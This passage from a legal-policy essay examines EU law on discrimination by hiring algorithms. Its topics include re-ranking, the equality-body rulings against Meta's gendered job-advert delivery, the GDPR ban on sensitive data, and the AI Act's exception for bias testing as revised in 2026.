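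These cases weigh against automatic re-ranking that treats the score as a measure of merit. But they concerned appointments, whereas re-ranking usually affects whom a recruiter looks at first. In *Badeck* (2000), the court was more lenient about selection for interview, accepting a scheme that guaranteed qualified women a share of the places. Re-ranking a longlist of qualified people is therefore easier to defend than using the same method to choose whom to hire.

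In *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), Weerts and colleagues question whether correcting an algorithm's scores should count as positive action. If a tool underrates women, they argue, the correction often just prevents discrimination and doesn't favour women. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reasoned similarly in September 2023, when it ruled that the dating app Breeze may, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Weerts and colleagues' argument is convincing when an employer can show that the scores are wrong. It is weaker when the employer only knows that fewer women reached the top of the list, since the scores might be accurate.

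Fabris and colleagues advise that, as a minimum, people oversee re-ranking and check its effects on groups and on individuals who particularly need protection, such as single parents and chronically ill people. This is sensible, because a method that balances gender may push a chronically ill man down the list without anyone noticing. But a recruiter who approves every list without reading it doesn't provide the individual assessment that *Marschall* required.

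### The rulings on Facebook's job adverts

Equality bodies have begun to apply the test to recruitment algorithms. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs on Facebook in several countries, including the Netherlands and France. Men saw 90.9% of the adverts for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Ali and colleagues had found the same pattern in the US in 2019.

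The Dutch women's rights foundation Clara Wichmann took the findings to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. The figures created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut. The institute found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025).

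France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies make sure job adverts don't discriminate. Meta rejected the ruling, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

The two rulings support the survey's claim that the general test works for algorithms, and they extend responsibility beyond employers to the platform that delivers an advert. Both bodies classed the discrimination as indirect, but Meta had acknowledged in the Dutch case that gender data can be part of the algorithm. Adams-Prassl and colleagues could use that kind of fact to argue for direct discrimination. Neither ruling binds Meta as a court judgment would, and Meta has refused to accept the French one, so the practical effect is uncertain.

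### Hidden discrimination and unprotected groups

Global Witness could gather its evidence because anyone can buy an advert on Facebook and see the gender of the audience. A rejected applicant has no such access to an employer's screening tool, so she cannot tell how it treated other women. The burden of proof shifts to the employer only once she presents some evidence, and in *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that discrimination law gives a rejected applicant no general right to the employer's information. However, an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count against it, and data protection law may give her another way to obtain it.

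In his April 2026 lecture, Zuiderveen Borgesius listed weak points in the law, including hidden discrimination and a ban on indirect discrimination that he called nuanced but vague. The vagueness has a purpose, since a fixed rule couldn't distinguish the cleaning company from the law firm, but it leaves employers unsure whether a tool is legal until a court decides.

He also pointed out that many discrimination statutes leave some people unprotected, such as the poor. A hiring tool that favours graduates of expensive universities may harm poor applicants of every ethnicity and gender, but EU directives don't protect them unless the practice also puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Simply adding wealth to the list of protected characteristics could backfire, as he noted in his article on pricing, because rich people could then challenge progressive taxes.

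EU discrimination law can also fail to protect people who belong to several protected groups. In *Parris* (2016), a case about age and sexual orientation, the Court of Justice refused to recognise discrimination based on a combination of characteristics when neither characteristic alone was enough to establish it. A migrant mother like the survey's JS could therefore struggle to win a case if she is disadvantaged only by the combination of her characteristics. FINDHR has produced a toolkit for policymakers on intersectional discrimination and redress.

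Zuiderveen Borgesius recommended strict enforcement of discrimination law, data protection law and the AI Act in the short term. He said new rules may be needed later and should be specific to each sector. He made similar proposals in his study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018). His reasoning is most detailed in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020), where he compares a general law on algorithms to a single statute for the whole industrial revolution. A wrong prediction may lead to a badly chosen advert in one sector and an arrest in another, so he thinks lawmakers should first ask what a sector's existing rules are for and whether algorithms undermine them.

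To improve enforcement, the same article proposes giving equality bodies powers to investigate and money to hire technical experts. It also suggests that lawmakers consider allowing only auditable systems for decisions about jobs. For hiring, these proposals seem more urgent than a longer list of protected characteristics. EU directives already cover all six characteristics in hiring, but an applicant can't use those directives if she can't find out how a tool treats people like her.

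## Whether employers may use sensitive data to test for bias

An employer that wants to check whether its hiring tool rejects too many people of Moroccan origin has to know which applicants are of Moroccan origin. Most employers don't know this, and the GDPR in principle bans them from recording it. Until July 2026, employers in the EU therefore seldom had a lawful way to run the test. A new exception now permits it under strict conditions, although applicants still don't have to reveal their origin.

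The ban covers special categories of data, which include any data that reveal a person's race, ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban therefore covers four of the six characteristics that EU law protects in hiring: ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and disability (as health data). It does not cover age and gender, so an employer may compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. This is probably one reason researchers know much more about gender bias than about other kinds.

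Marvin van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023) that employers can't avoid the ban by guessing an applicant's ethnicity from a surname or photo, because the ban also covers inferred data. They point out that such rules were partly meant to prevent discrimination. In 1973 the Council of Europe advised against recording information that might lead to it. That makes sense as a protection against a prejudiced recruiter, who can't reject people for a religion he doesn't know about. But a model can pick up ethnicity from proxies that nobody has identified, and the ban then makes the resulting bias harder to notice.

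The Dutch agency that pays student grants, for example, looked for fraud with a system that used a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. An auditor needs ethnicity data to check whether these details act as proxies for ethnicity, because the check involves trying to predict ethnicity from them. According to van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the organisation that audited the system had no such data and tested other groups instead. Such a test can give a first impression, but it can't show how the system treats a specific ethnic group.

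### Why consent seldom works

The GDPR lifts the ban if someone explicitly consents, but the consent must be specific, informed and freely given. An applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, considers it unlikely that current or future employees can consent freely to an employer's request. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that an applicant's consent is generally invalid.

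Fabris and colleagues also doubt consent in the legal part of the survey, but elsewhere they rely on it. In the practical part, they favour methods that need group data only while developers train a model, partly because these work even if only some job seekers have consented. They also recommend optional surveys of applicants and campaigns in which people donate their data. They don't explain how this advice fits with their doubts about consent.

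The two can be compatible if whoever asks for the data has no say in who gets the job. People who donated their CVs to FINDHR, for example, weren't applying for jobs at the universities that collected them. An optional question on an employer's own application form is harder to defend, because an applicant can't know whether the recruiter will see that she left it blank.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that an employer could ask rejected applicants for sensitive data after filling the post, when the applicants have little left to lose. They acknowledge that the employer may find the question awkward, and that the answers won't be representative if too many people refuse. The employer would also need answers from successful applicants to calculate a selection rate, but anyone it has hired is now an employee, whose consent is doubtful again.

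Refusals can badly distort the result. Suppose a tool shortlists 20 of 100 minority applicants and 30% of everyone else. If all 20 shortlisted minority applicants answer the survey but only 40 of the 80 rejected ones do, their selection rate appears to be 20 out of 60, or 33%. If all non-minority applicants answer, a real disadvantage of ten percentage points looks like a small advantage. Voluntary data is therefore more useful for developing and comparing methods than for showing that a particular employer's tool is fair.

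### The arguments for and against an exception

The GDPR's other exceptions offered little help when van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote their article. The exceptions for employment law, research and substantial public interest depend on a further EU or national law, and the two researchers found none that allowed organisations to test AI for discrimination. Dutch law, for instance, lets employers use health data to help staff return to work after illness, but this does not cover auditing software. The exception for legal claims might help an employer already in a dispute, but hardly one that wants to test a tool before anyone complains.

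Some discrimination scholars disagreed, and one wanted to "myth bust" the idea that data protection law prevents the collection of equality data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius looked for a detailed argument for the scholars' view but didn't find one.

They summarise the case for and against a new exception in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a short piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The main argument in favour is that organisations could test their systems for discrimination. Testing might also increase people's trust in AI.

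But people may feel uneasy if a company stores their religion or sexual orientation, and any store of sensitive data can leak. A company could also collect such data for other purposes and claim that it was only auditing its AI. Even with the data, a company may not be able to remove the bias, because the techniques are immature.

The last objection is stronger against correcting bias than against detecting it. An employer can compare two selection rates without any advanced technique, and it can stop using a tool that fails the test if it can't fix the problem. The objection about misuse is more serious because the risk starts as soon as a company stores the data, while applicants benefit only if the company runs the test properly and acts on the result.

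The two authors kept changing their minds while they wrote. Sometimes they agreed that an exception was a good idea, and then one would sleep on it and call the other to say the risks were too high. They concluded that how to strike the balance is a political decision, which lawmakers should ideally make after a thorough debate. If lawmakers adopted an exception, one possible safeguard would be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test environment in which data protection authorities would check how organisations store and use the data.

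### What the AI Act requires

EU lawmakers chose an exception in the AI Act. The survey's June 2025 version still calls the act a proposal, but the EU had adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force that August. The act classifies software for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Its narrow exemptions for minor tasks don't apply to systems that profile people, as a program that scores CVs almost certainly does.

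Most duties fall on the provider. This is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An employer that buys the system is a deployer, but it becomes a provider if it substantially modifies the system or uses it for a different purpose.

Under Article 10, a provider must examine the data it uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It has to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The act doesn't define bias, and van Bekkum notes that even a calculation error might count, so a provider can't tell from the text how much checking is enough.

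Article 10(5) allowed providers to use special categories of data for this work where "strictly necessary". They had to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
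- The provider doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Van Bekkum identified several limits. The exception applied only to high-risk systems, which excluded the dating app Breeze, even though the Dutch equality body had told it to correct its algorithm. The exception also covered providers but not employers that only used a tool. On van Bekkum's reading, providers could look for bias only in the datasets used for development, not in the finished model or in how a customer used it.

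"Strictly necessary" is also a demanding test. Under the case law of the Court of Justice, it rules out using sensitive data if a less intrusive method would also be effective. For example, an employer that can answer its question with data on gender alone may not also collect data on religion.

### What changed in July 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and to relax the exception so that the use of sensitive data would only have to be "necessary". The EU's data protection bodies objected in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026 and recommended keeping strict necessity, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Parliament and the Council then restored the stricter test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

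The result is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 10(5) was due to apply. It deleted that provision and moved the exception to a new Article 4a, with the same six conditions. The exception now also covers deployers, and AI systems that are not high-risk. An employer may therefore test a tool it has bought, and Breeze may use ethnicity data if it meets the conditions. But Article 4a expressly creates no duty for employers to look for bias.

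The duties for hiring systems now apply from 2 December 2027. The slides for Zuiderveen Borgesius's April 2026 lecture give 2 August 2026, which was the official date at the time. The postponement doesn't delay the exception, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare for their new duties. Employers can also use the exception now.

Many tools may escape the new duties for longer. A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, such as public employment services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. These rules give providers a reason to launch early and change little, though software that needs frequent updates may not stay exempt for long.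 Discrimination law applies to all these tools in the meantime.

### What the exception leaves unsolved

The European Union extended the exception because deployers' actions can also cause bias. This removes two of the limits that van Bekkum criticised but leaves one in place. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a still refers to the duty to examine development data. If van Bekkum's reading is right, an employer may use ethnicity data to test a screening tool in operation, but the vendor may use it only to examine development data, even though the vendor knows the tool much better.

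The employer can't simply send its applicants' data to the vendor either, because the conditions forbid access by other parties. It is unclear whether an outside auditor working on the employer's instructions counts as another party. A small company without its own data scientists may therefore be unable to use the exception in practice.

The exception also covers only AI. A simple program that follows fixed rules may fall outside the act's definition, although a fixed rule such as rejecting every letter with a spelling error can discriminate. Article 4a also doesn't seem to let an employer collect ethnicity data just to study its human recruiters. That makes it harder to answer the survey's main question, whether a tool is less biased than the low-tech alternative.

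Where the exception applies, the employer no longer needs applicants' consent to lift the ban, but it still can't make them answer, so the problem of unrepresentative replies remains. It could infer ethnicity from names, but wrong guesses would make the comparison between groups less accurate. Employers may also hesitate to test because a result that shows bias could become evidence against them.

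Fabris and colleagues recommended that lawmakers extend the exception beyond high-risk systems and to other jurisdictions. The EU has now made the first change. Illinois goes further in one respect by requiring employers that rely solely on AI to assess video interviews to collect and report candidates' race and ethnicity. Such a duty would produce more evidence than a permission employers can ignore, but it would also give employers far more sensitive data.

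For researchers, the survey recommends work on techniques that reduce this risk. One is multiparty computation, which lets organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose an employer and an equality body want to count the minority applicants on a shortlist:

1. Each applicant's answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Her phone picks a random number, say 37, and sends it to the employer.
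2. It subtracts that number from her answer and sends the result to the equality body. If she answered yes, this is 1 − 37, or −36.
3. The employer and the equality body each add up the numbers they have received, and then add their two totals together. The random numbers cancel out, which leaves the number of people who answered yes.

If they do the same for rejected applicants, they can calculate selection rates. Neither party learns any individual's answer unless the two combine their records. If such a method works well enough, the strict necessity requirement arguably means employers must use it instead of an ordinary database of applicants' ethnicity.

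A small total can still reveal an individual's data, for example if only one person is on the shortlist. Noise injection, which the survey also recommends, adds a small random error to prevent this. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 2,000 but makes a count of five nearly useless, so the method is least helpful for small groups, such as blind applicants to a single employer.

The survey also calls for audits that protect trade secrets, but doesn't describe a procedure. An auditor could, for example, submit pairs of invented applications and see only the scores. This would need no real person's sensitive data, but it couldn't show how the tool treats actual applicants.

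The 2026 regulation may help with enforcement too. Equality bodies can request documentation that exists under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises AI products. The authority can demand it from the vendor or employer. Rejected applicants who can't see how a tool works could therefore benefit when an equality body uses this documentation to investigate. However, providers of hiring tools don't have to produce most of it until December 2027.
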